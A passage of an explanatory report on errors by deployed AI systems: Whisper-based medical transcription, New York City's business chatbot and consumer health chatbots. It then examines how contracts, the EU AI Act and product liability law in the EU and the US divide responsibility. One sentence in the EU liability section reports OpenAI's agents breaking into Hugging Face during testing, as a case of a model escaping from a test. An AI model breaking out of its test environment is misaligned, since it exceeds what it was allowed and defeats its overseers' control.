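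OpenAI had warned against this kind of use. In its model card for *Whisper*, the company recommends against using the model in settings where errors can have serious consequences. It acknowledges that the model can invent text and strongly recommends that users test it in their own setting before relying on it.

Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* that by October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had nevertheless started using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Nabla's tool erased the original recording. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth".

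Nabla (2024) responded in *How Nabla uses Whisper* that it had trained its own version of the model on 7,000 hours of medical recordings. The product splits each draft note into separate facts, and a language model searches the transcript and other patient information for evidence of each one. The doctor then reviews the note soon after the visit. Nabla argued that storing every recording would raise more privacy problems than it solved, but it let doctors keep a recording if their employer allowed it and the patient agreed.

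Sharing recordings of medical appointments raises privacy concerns. A California legislator told Burke and Schellmann that she had refused to let a health network share the recording of her child's appointment with technology companies.

But Nabla's automatic check cannot catch a sentence that the speech model invents, because the sentence becomes part of the transcript that the check searches for evidence. The main safeguard is then the doctor's memory. She would surely notice a sentence about a murder, but after a full day of appointments she might not remember whether a patient had mentioned taking a particular drug.

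Two days later, Nabla (2024) reported finding no invented text when it ran the 187 problem clips through its own model. This is encouraging, but Whisper itself was by then inventing text in only 12 of them, so the improvement over the current Whisper was smaller than it looked. Koenecke and colleagues had also picked the clips because Whisper failed on them, so a different model could do well on all 187 and still invent text elsewhere. The same caution applies to their finding that systems from five other companies produced no comparable inventions on these clips.

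A hospital that switched to another supplier would still have to check how well the new system worked for its stroke patients. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, compared six systems using transcripts from October 2023. All six had word error rates six to ten percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia. The products have changed since then, but a supplier that publishes only an average error rate could still be hiding a difference like this.

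Researchers and engineers noticed the invented text in the transcripts, but the patients it might harm had little chance to spot it. If a note lists a drug the patient never mentioned, her next doctor has no obvious reason to doubt it. Burke and Schellmann explained that it is hard to know how the transcripts affect patients because medical consultations are confidential.

### A city chatbot that got the city's laws wrong

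New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. Reporters from The Markup and The City, two non-profit news organisations, tested it the following year. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. It also told shops they could refuse cash, although the city had banned this in 2020. Lincoln Daily News' *New York City defends AI chatbot* adds that the chatbot gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour after it had risen to $16.

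New York's government had passed the cash law itself, whereas neither Cass nor Nabla was the organisation that knew its users' setting best. A city employee who dealt with that law could have exposed the error by asking the chatbot one question. It is unclear whether the chatbot lacked the right documents or used them badly, but the same test would have caught either fault.

City officials understood that chatbots could give harmful wrong answers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) describes a panel at which Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, brought up a wrong answer from an Air Canada chatbot that had led to a lawsuit. "That can't happen to government," he said. A partner at Nuvalence, which worked on the city's chatbot, recalled that in every conversation with Kim's team the question was "How do we get to yes?" The general concern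 about wrong answers did not lead anyone to find out in time which ones this chatbot gave.

Mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot by saying that people have to try technology in a real environment to iron out the problems. Some faults do appear only in use, but the business owners trying this chatbot did not know the right answers. The city later added a notice telling them not to treat the replies as legal or professional advice. The notice helps users who already suspect an answer is wrong, but users who don't know the law can't easily tell which answers to check. If they have to check every answer, they have little need for the chatbot.

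A business owner who followed the advice could have broken the law. Some of the harm would have fallen on people who had never used the chatbot, such as a waiter who lost part of his tips or a tenant who lost a flat.

The chatbot stayed online for almost two years after the reporters published their findings. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", listed it as a possible saving, and put its cost at around half a million dollars. According to The Markup, a member of his transition team had read the reporters' work and suggested cutting the chatbot. The city had taken it down by 4 February. The chatbot had been part of a larger project to put city services online, which the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* described as poorly managed.

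### Health advice without a hospital in between

NEDA and New York City were each an intermediary between a supplier and the public, as hospitals are between Nabla and their patients. People who type their symptoms into a general chatbot do so without an intermediary, so they supply all the context themselves and may not know which details matter.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) summarises a randomised study by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public. Language models working alone identified the correct medical condition in 94.9% of the scenarios, but people who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

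These two figures alone don't show what went wrong. People may have left out an important symptom, or chosen the wrong condition when the model suggested several, including the right one. The figures also don't show how well people would have done without a chatbot. But the difference is so large that a company can't use the score a model gets on its own to predict how well customers will do with its help.

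In July 2026, Hua and colleagues studied the start of such conversations. They wrote four cases in which a patient opens with a short, harmless-sounding message and mentions something dangerous later. They tested OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models that resembled the companies' consumer chatbots at the time. In nine of twelve conversations, the model's first reply gave advice on home treatment before the patient had answered any questions.

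One patient first suggests that her vomiting may be food poisoning. She later says that she takes insulin for diabetes, has skipped it and is breathing strangely, which together suggest a life-threatening complication. None of the three models' first replies included a question about long-term illnesses or regular medication, and one model recommended bland foods such as toast and rice. A patient who stopped reading there and went to bed could have been in serious danger.

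The team then gave the models a short instruction to ask the most important questions first. This stopped all the early home-treatment advice, but in the vomiting case only one of the three models used its first reply to ask about illness or medication, the question needed to bring out the decisive fact. The models did better when the patient opened with chest pain, which sounds alarming. The study covered only four cases, so it can show that the problem occurs but not how often. All three companies have since released newer models.

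A larger experiment suggests that better instructions can help. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that offered 5,960 American adults a chatbot to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some got a chatbot with minimal instructions, and others one of two versions that followed a structured plan. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations judged that the structured versions covered more and fitted the patient's health better, and they rated safety similarly high in all groups. Participants who used the structured versions also more often felt prepared, but this is weaker evidence, since the Turkish students in the maths experiment overestimated how much they had learned. The trial did not measure whether the appointments went better.

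Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI product for consumers, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced this figure to 33 of 64 answers about four cases, each presented in 16 variations. Unlike a normal conversation, the original test also required the chatbot to choose one of four letters and barred it from asking questions.

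Fraile Navarro and colleagues put one version of each of those four cases to six other models and varied the format:

| Patient's message | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Ordinary prose | 50% |

The prose answers did worst, whereas one would expect the opposite if the artificial test were simply unfair to the models. But all the failed prose answers recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which the graders scored one level below going to an emergency department immediately. In 60% of the prose answers, the model also made its advice about more urgent care depend on something the patient should check or report. A doctor might well say the same thing on the telephone. The safety of this advice depends on whether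 the patient can check and has someone to help her, which a single-message test leaves out.

These results show that 51.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would misjudge real emergencies, but they do not show that it is safe, because the team could not get access to it in Australia. Ramaswamy's finding about borderline cases may matter more in practice. The chatbot's advice in these cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the patient mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. A doctor might hear the same reassurance from a relative in the room and know to discount it.

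### Why the cases do not add up to a rate of harm

| System | Fact about the setting | Who knew it | Who found the problem | Who was at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | Users may have an eating disorder | NEDA and the original clinicians | An outside consultant | Users |
| Whisper-based tools | Some patients pause for a long time, and doctors go quiet during examinations | Therapists and ward staff | Researchers and engineers | Patients |
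| New York's chatbot | The city's laws on cash, tips and wages | City staff | Reporters | Business owners, workers and tenants |
| General health chatbots | An illness or drug that makes a common symptom dangerous | The patient | Researchers | The patient |

In every row, somebody already had the relevant fact, and outsiders publicised the problem. Suppliers and deployers sometimes find such errors themselves, but a company that catches a bad answer in its own tests usually fixes it without publicising it. Published cases therefore come mostly from organisations whose checks failed.

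A lack of complaints is just as hard to interpret. Nabla stated in October 2024 that its tool had processed 9 million medical visits and that users had never reported invented text as a significant issue. If one note in 10,000 contained a serious invention, there would be 900 such notes. With 45,000 clinicians using the tool, only about one in 50 would have come across one, and some of those would have missed the error. The company could receive almost no complaints whether the true number was 900 or zero.

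The cases also can't show whether expert systems did less harm per use, since doctors rarely used most of those systems. General models answer far more questions, and reporters can test a public chatbot from their desks, which they couldn't do with a hospital terminal. Expert systems would therefore have produced fewer known cases even if they had been just as dangerous per use.

Researchers could measure failure in the Epic sepsis study and the Turkish school experiment because they had results for everyone, including patients who triggered no alert and students who did not complain. Clinicians could still partly measure Tessa's failure by running the old messages through both versions and grading the replies without knowing which version wrote them. This would show which version gave more bad advice, but not how many people followed it.

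## How contracts and law assign responsibility along the chain

NEDA and Cass disagreed in public about what their contract allowed only after the chatbot Tessa had given dieting advice. With a general model, the parties usually first divide responsibility by contract, because an integrator or a hospital has to accept the model maker's terms before using the model. Regulators and courts mostly get involved later, but they can override the contract on some points.

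### Human review and disclosure

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in November 2026, sets conditions for what it calls high-risk recommendations. These include diagnosing a medical condition, recommending a drug or its dose, and advising someone on a specific legal matter. They also include deciding whether a student has cheated and grading an exam that determines admission or graduation, unless the exam is multiple choice. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it. The customer must also tell the person affected that AI helped produce the advice or decision.

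A hospital with an antibiotic assistant built on Claude would therefore need a doctor to review each suggestion and have to tell the patient about the AI. A maths tutor like the one in the Turkish experiment would probably not be subject to these conditions, because it doesn't do grading that decides a pupil's future, though Anthropic has separate guidelines for products that serve minors. The conditions also don't apply to general information or internal drafts.

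In an earlier *Usage Policy Update*, Anthropic explained that its rules for high-risk uses applied when a model's output reached consumers, and not to dealings between businesses. The rules now apply to anyone who uses the company's products to make a high-risk recommendation.

Anthropic's policy defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output "in that field", and with a licence if the law requires one. This tests knowledge of the field, so a doctor on her first night at a hospital would pass without knowing which drugs still work there. Yet under the policy she "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the advice. Anthropic could hardly write a separate test for every ward, but the hospital could, for instance by letting only doctors who have seen the current drug-resistance figures approve the assistant's suggestions.

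OpenAI bars customers from providing tailored legal or medical advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson points out that people can still ask the company's models about medicine and law, and regards the change as essentially an attempt to limit liability. The lawyer Brenda Leong defends such terms in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, arguing that users have some responsibility to understand that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser". It is reasonable to expect this of someone who chooses to consult a chatbot, but a patient whose doctor consulted one never made that choice.

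### Disclaimers, indemnities and caps

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make business customers responsible for judging whether the model's output suits their purpose and whether a human should review it. Anthropic supplies the output "as is", with no warranty that it is accurate or fit for a particular purpose.

The terms include two indemnities, which are promises to cover claims outsiders bring against the other party. Anthropic covers customers against claims that their authorised use infringes intellectual property, but makes no similar promise about injuries. The customer covers Anthropic against claims related to the customer's breach of the usage policy or to data the customer supplied. Apart from these indemnities, neither side owes the other more than the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and neither owes anything for indirect losses.

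Suppose a hospital has paid $50,000 in fees over the past year, and a court orders it to pay $2 million to a patient injured partly because of the assistant's advice. Under these terms, the hospital could recover at most $50,000 from Anthropic, and quite possibly nothing. If the patient also sued Anthropic, and the hospital had used the assistant's suggestions without a doctor's review, the hospital might have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any damages, with no cap.

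The indemnity for customer data could matter even to a careful hospital. If the hospital supplied a resistance table that was two years out of date, the terms as worded would require it to cover a claim against Anthropic about that table, even if a doctor had reviewed the advice. The hospital would not have to cover the claim to the extent that it arose from Anthropic's own breach of the law or the agreement.

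The commercial argument for these terms is fair. Anthropic may earn a few cents from a question about antibiotics and cannot see the ward. If it had to insure every customer's medical decisions, it would have to charge hospitals much more or turn them away. But the hospital can't see inside the model either, and the terms leave it with the cost of errors from the model's training as well as errors from the hospital's own table. A large hospital group may be able to negotiate better terms, but a single school probably can't.

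An integrator has one contract with the model's supplier and another with its customer. If it buys the model "as is" but promises a hospital that its assistant is accurate, it bears the loss when the model's errors make the assistant inaccurate. One serious injury may bankrupt a small integrator, so the hospital should ask about its insurance as well as its promises.

Disputes under Anthropic's terms go to arbitrators in San Francisco or Dublin, not to a jury. Arbitration is usually private, so these cases are unlikely to produce the public rulings that lawyers already lacked in the 1980s.

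### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The patient has signed none of these contracts, and the EU's AI Act creates duties that don't depend on them. The Act covers companies based anywhere, including American model makers, if they place general-purpose models or AI systems on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

| Role | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
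| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, explain its capabilities and limits to integrators, publish a summary of the training data and follow a copyright policy | Since August 2025 |
| Provider of one of the most powerful such models | Also test for and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | Since August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks throughout the system's life, test it, write instructions and design it so that people can oversee it | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
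| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check that the input data it controls are suitable, and monitor and report problems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce model makers' duties on 2 August 2026, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The office can now demand information from these companies and fine them.

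Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples that include software that scores exams and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Software that helps doctors choose a treatment is usually a medical device under EU law, and it is high-risk under the Act if an outside body must assess it before sale, which is generally the case. A chatbot that only helps pupils practise may not be high-risk, but a tutor that measures what each pupil has learned and uses the result to steer the lessons may be, so the old Cognitive Tutors might have qualified.

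The duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as exam scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, confirms both new dates. Lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Most systems already on the market by the new dates will be exempt from the duties unless someone significantly changes their design, which gives suppliers some reason to sell early and avoid such changes afterwards.

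The same Regulation softened a duty on deployers, who previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough and now have to take measures to support that understanding. It also lists expert systems and systems built on general models among the types of high-risk system that outside bodies may assess. A company selling something like MYCIN in Europe today could therefore face many of the same duties as one selling a chatbot.

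### When a hospital becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that bought a general AI office assistant and instructed it to recommend drug doses could become a provider by changing the system's purpose, even if it trained no model and wrote no code.

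This seems right, because only the hospital would have chosen to use the assistant for doses. But it might know very little about how the assistant worked, so the original provider must give it the necessary information and technical access, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers must also agree in writing on what information and help the suppliers will give. The European Union's 2026 amendments made breaches of both duties punishable by fines. An integrator that can't get answers from a model maker will then be able to invoke these duties, but only where the system is high-risk.

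A company that retrains a model could also become a model provider itself. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models set an approximate threshold for this. The modification has to use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations in training as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) times the number of pieces of text it trains on. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces of text, this gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of which is 2.1 × 10²⁴. A hospital that trained the same model further on 100 million pieces of text from its own notes would use 4.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations, or one 50,000th of the threshold.

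The threshold is easy to apply and spares small teams the paperwork required of a model maker, but it is a poor guide to safety. A modification well below the threshold could have produced the medical version of Llama that gave far more unsafe answers than the original. The team that makes such a change may still have duties as the provider of a high-risk system, but those duties do not start until 2027 or 2028.

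### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

A regulator can fine a company under the AI Act, but the fine doesn't go to the injured patient. She can seek compensation under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 product liability rules. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier products.

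The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product. Its explanatory paragraphs make clear that this includes software customers use over the internet, and that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. For the software it covers, the directive settles the product-or-service question that Frank and Mortimer discussed in the 1980s.

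A court decides whether a product is defective by considering how safe the public is entitled to expect it to be, including in foreseeable misuse. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The notice New York City added to its chatbot would therefore not have been a complete defence, nor would a line telling doctors to verify every answer.

Several of the rules concern the chain directly:

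- The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer that built it into a product. A model maker whose model sits inside a medical assistant could be liable in this way. It has a defence if the fault lay in the integrator's design or instructions.
- Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer. They can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part they had not affected.
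- An organisation that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer. This could include a hospital that builds its own assistant, even one that runs on public money.
- If several of these parties are liable, the injured person can claim the whole sum from any of them. They then divide the cost among themselves.
- No contract can limit what they owe the injured person.

The last two rules are the most useful to a patient. Anthropic's cap might still affect what an integrator can recover from Anthropic afterwards, but it could not reduce the patient's compensation. A manufacturer also cannot reduce its liability to her by pointing out that a doctor should have noticed the error. This helps keep the doctor from becoming the liability sink that Porter and colleagues feared, because the patient has a second party to sue.

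The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But if her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court will presume a defect. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

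These rules have gaps. Information is not a product, so a wrong dose in the text of a hospital's antibiotic guide would not by itself make the guide a defective product. A court would have to decide whether the fault lay in the guide or in the software that used it, which could be hard when the software retrieves text from the guide. The rules cover death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. They don't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or poor teaching, so a waiter who lost tips because of New York's chatbot would have no claim under rules like these, nor would a student who did worse in an exam. The rules also exclude free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, although an integrator that sells a product containing it can be liable for defects in that software.

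### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A hospital that only buys and uses an assistant is normally not a manufacturer, so a patient who thinks the hospital was careless has to rely on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

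In October 2026 the European Parliament argued about bringing back AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes in your house, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

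Even without a new law, the new Product Liability Directive will treat AI software that injures someone much as it treats a physical product such as a phone charger. The AI Act is mainly about preventing harm, and much of the part that concerns hospitals is not yet in force. The better case for a new law rests on the gaps between the two, such as financial loss and harm caused by careless deployers.

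Harm during testing is another gap, because a model that escapes from a test may not yet be on the market. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act to cover testing and development, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Jahangir's guests describe other members of Parliament who see gaps in the law. One of them, Axel Voss, is from the same centre-right group as Kokalari, so the split doesn't follow party lines exactly.

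### Component suppliers in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and it is more lenient toward component makers. Many courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under its component-supplier doctrine, a supplier is liable only if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective.

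DuPont benefited from this approach in the 1990s. Vitek had used DuPont's Teflon in jaw implants that broke down inside patients. DuPont had told Vitek that it did not make Teflon for medical use and that Vitek would have to rely on its own medical judgement. Courts generally refused to hold DuPont liable, reasoning that a supplier of a material with many safe uses should not have to become an expert in each of them. Vitek went bankrupt, which left many patients with nobody they could sue successfully.

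A model maker can argue that its model is like Teflon, with thousands of uses that the maker cannot study one by one. The comparison works well for errors like an outdated resistance table. It is weaker for errors that would be dangerous in any setting, such as Whisper's invented sentences, which look more like a defect in the component. The maker of a hosted model can also change it after the sale, which DuPont could not do with a piece of Teflon.

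Under this doctrine, a model maker may reduce its liability by staying out of a hospital's integration work, even when its help could make the product safer. If it sends engineers to help fit the model to the hospital's wards, it learns more about what could go wrong there, but it also comes closer to taking a substantial part in the integration.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is an early indication of how courts might apply the doctrine to AI. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued the app's maker, its founders and Google, where the founders had worked on language models before leaving to start the company. Google said the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not designed or managed the app.

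In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google was substantially involved in integrating its models into the app.

That ruling decided only whether the claims could proceed, so the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Google never had to answer them at trial, because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. The ruling shows that a court can regard a general model as a component, but it doesn't bind other judges. It also rested on an unusually close relationship between the two companies. There would be much less evidence of substantial participation if an integrator merely paid for access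 to a model.

### What American hospitals must check

The FDA updated its guidance on clinical decision support in January 2026. Software that advises health professionals can still avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a professional's decision, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its advice independently. A chatbot that advises patients directly doesn't qualify.

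The agency used to be stricter about software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new guidance, it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency remains more cautious about urgent decisions, because a doctor may not have time to review the reasoning behind a recommendation.

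The last condition has the same weakness as the FDA's draft policy of the 1980s, since a doctor can follow the reasoning without noticing that it relies on a wrong local figure. With a general model, the explanation it writes may also not describe how it reached the answer. Reed and colleagues warn that such explanations need not be true, and that people may in time approve whatever the system suggests.

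Since May 2025, a 2024 rule has also required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the tools they use to support care decisions rely on factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. For example, one formula estimated kidney function differently for Black patients, which could make their kidneys appear healthier than they were and so affect their drug doses.

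The hospital bears this duty even if the supplier chose the formula. Officials judging whether its efforts were reasonable can consider the hospital's size, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, and what the developer had told it. This is fairer than expecting a rural clinic to audit a language model. The formula had a visible entry for race, but a general model may infer a patient's background from her name or the wording of a note, and a hospital that checks only the list of inputs would miss that.

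### One dosing error in two legal systems

Suppose a hospital buys an assistant from an integrator that built it on a general model. A doctor asks for a dose of gentamicin for a patient who has just left intensive care. Gentamicin can damage hearing, and patients with weak kidneys need it less often because they clear it slowly. The assistant finds a normal kidney result from three days earlier and suggests 400 milligrams every 24 hours. A newer result shows that the patient's kidneys are failing, but the intensive care machine stores it under a different name, and the integrator's software doesn't search for that name. The doctor accepts the suggestion, and the patient permanently loses much of her hearing.

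| Party | In the EU, for a product sold after 8 December 2026 | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Liable under national law if careless | Liable if a reasonably careful doctor would have checked the latest result |
| Hospital | Liable under national law if careless, or as a manufacturer if it built the assistant | Usually liable for the carelessness of doctors it employs, and for its own |
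| Integrator | Liable if the assistant was defective, even if the integrator was careful | Possibly liable for a defect or carelessness, depending on the state |
| Model maker | Liable if the model was a defective component, unless the fault lay in the integrator's design | Probably not liable unless the model was defective or it helped with the integration |

In the EU, the patient would probably claim against the integrator first. She would argue that the public is entitled to expect a dosing tool to use the latest kidney result, or at least to show the date of the one it used. The integrator might reply that the hospital never mentioned the second machine. That would be a weak answer if hospitals often have more than one, because the court can consider how other systems would foreseeably affect the product. She could also ask the court to order the integrator to disclose its records, which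 might show which result the software had retrieved.

If she wins €400,000 from the integrator, the integrator could try to recover some of it from the model maker. The model maker would argue that its model reasoned correctly from the wrong kidney result it was given. The integrator would have a better case if the prompt had included the date and the model had ignored it, but the model maker might then rely on a liability cap in its contract. Under the Directive, an integrator can waive its right to recover from the maker of a defective software component if that maker is a very small or small company. It is less clear whether a large model maker's cap would hold, and national courts may have to decide.

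The AI Act would add little for now because its high-risk duties won't apply to this kind of assistant until August 2028, although EU medical device law already applies. Once those duties apply, the integrator's instructions should cover the data the assistant needs, and the hospital will have to check that the data it controls are suitable. This would give both a reason to discuss the second machine before an accident.

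In the United States, the patient would probably sue the doctor and the hospital first. Doctors know that gentamicin is dangerous for people with weak kidneys, so she would have a strong case that this doctor should have looked for a recent kidney test result. She wouldn't need to prove anything about the software. The hospital's insurer might then pay and try to recover the money from the integrator, whose contract could limit the claim.

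The patient could sue the integrator directly, but she might first have to persuade the court that the assistant was a product. The integrator would also argue that a trained doctor stood between its software and the patient. If the screen hadn't shown the date of the kidney result, the doctor could not have properly reviewed the basis for the dose. That would weaken both this argument and any claim that the assistant was exempt from FDA regulation.

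The patient could be compensated in full in either system, but a different party would probably pay. In the EU, that is likely to be the integrator, which therefore has a strong reason to find the second machine before the next accident. In the American case, the doctor's or the hospital's insurer may pay, and the integrator may hardly notice unless the hospital sues or stops buying.

### Whether the cheapest preventer should pay

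The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a financial reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent.

Suppose 100 hospitals use the gentamicin assistant, and its dosing errors cause €5 million of harm a year, €3 million of it in cases where the patient has no kidney result. The integrator could block the software from suggesting a dose in those cases, at a cost of €200,000 a year. The hospitals could prevent the same harm by having pharmacists check, at €10,000 each or €1 million in total. On these invented figures, the integrator should pay for this harm, because it would then spend €200,000 to avoid a €3 million loss, whereas the hospitals would have to spend five times as much on prevention.

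The best argument for making suppliers liable for errors that would occur in any setting is that one correction protects every customer. A model maker can sometimes protect the customers of many integrators at once. Frank and Mortimer pointed out in the 1980s that a supplier can also spread the cost through its prices.

The other €2 million of harm comes from newer results on machines the integrator doesn't know about. To prevent it, each hospital has to list its machines, which costs €2,000 per hospital and €200,000 in total. The integrator then has to connect the machines, for €300,000. Together, the two steps cost a quarter of the harm they would prevent, but neither prevents any harm alone. No single party is the cheapest preventer. If either the integrator or the hospitals bear the whole loss, the other side has no financial reason to do its part.

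If the hospitals and the integrator share the loss equally, each hospital can save €10,000 by spending €2,000, and the integrator can save €1 million by spending €300,000. Both sides then have a reason to act, provided each trusts the other to do its part. This is close to Reed and colleagues' recommendation that regulation allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

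The simpler rule can work when the parties know each other and know what to ask for, because a liable integrator could pay each hospital €2,000 for its list, or require the list in the contract, and still be better off. It works less well for a model maker with thousands of customers whose wards it has never seen, and it fails if the integrator doesn't suspect that a second machine exists.

Sharing responsibility also has drawbacks. A judge has to decide each party's share after the accident, knowing less than any of them did, and the parties may spend more on lawyers than on precautions. If the law assigns larger shares to those who knew more, it can also reward a company for not finding out. The rule from Barrett and colleagues, under which an organisation takes on a task if it could develop the ability to do it, would remove much of that reward.

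The patient shouldn't have to wait while the companies argue about their shares of the compensation. The EU handles this well by letting her collect everything from any one liable manufacturer. But a hospital that only bought the assistant doesn't yet have the same reason to tell the integrator about its machines. The hospital's duty to check its data under the AI Act might give it one from August 2028. Until then, the integrator can ask for a list of the machines before it signs the contract.

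## How local knowledge is being rebuilt

A list of a hospital's machines helps an integrator connect an assistant to them, but it doesn't show how well the assistant works. Somebody has to test it on the hospital's own patients. Some hospitals do this themselves. In 2026 the largest AI suppliers put billions of dollars into sending engineers to fit models to customers' work.

### How many hospitals test on their own patients

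In a paper published in January 2025, Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 US hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey about their software. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, such as Epic's model for sepsis, according to the University of Minnesota. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked them for bias.

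Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had built their own, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger system. Hospitals that buy models from a distant supplier need local testing more than those that build their own, which already employ people who can do it.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the next year's survey. The table shows the share of hospitals using any models that checked all or most of them.

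| Type of hospital, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals with predictive models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Small, remote "critical access" hospitals | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Government-owned hospitals | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Independent hospitals | 41% | 31% | 38% |

The overall figures had risen from 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias in 2023, but the accuracy figure for independent hospitals fell from 44% to 41%. Independent hospitals were also much less likely to use predictive models at all (37%, compared with 86% of hospitals that belong to a system), so many of the hospitals least able to test a model don't have one yet.

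The true figures may be lower. Only about half of the hospitals responded, and they described their own work. The question covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes because a sister hospital had run the test. A sister hospital's test is a poor substitute for a local one, since the accuracy of the first Epic sepsis model varied widely between hospitals in one network. Another 15% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had checked their models for accuracy, although the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's software.

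Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this with banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check the same financial model. This overlap works in banks because each group has a different job. A hospital that makes four committees generally accountable may have recreated Nissenbaum's problem of many hands.

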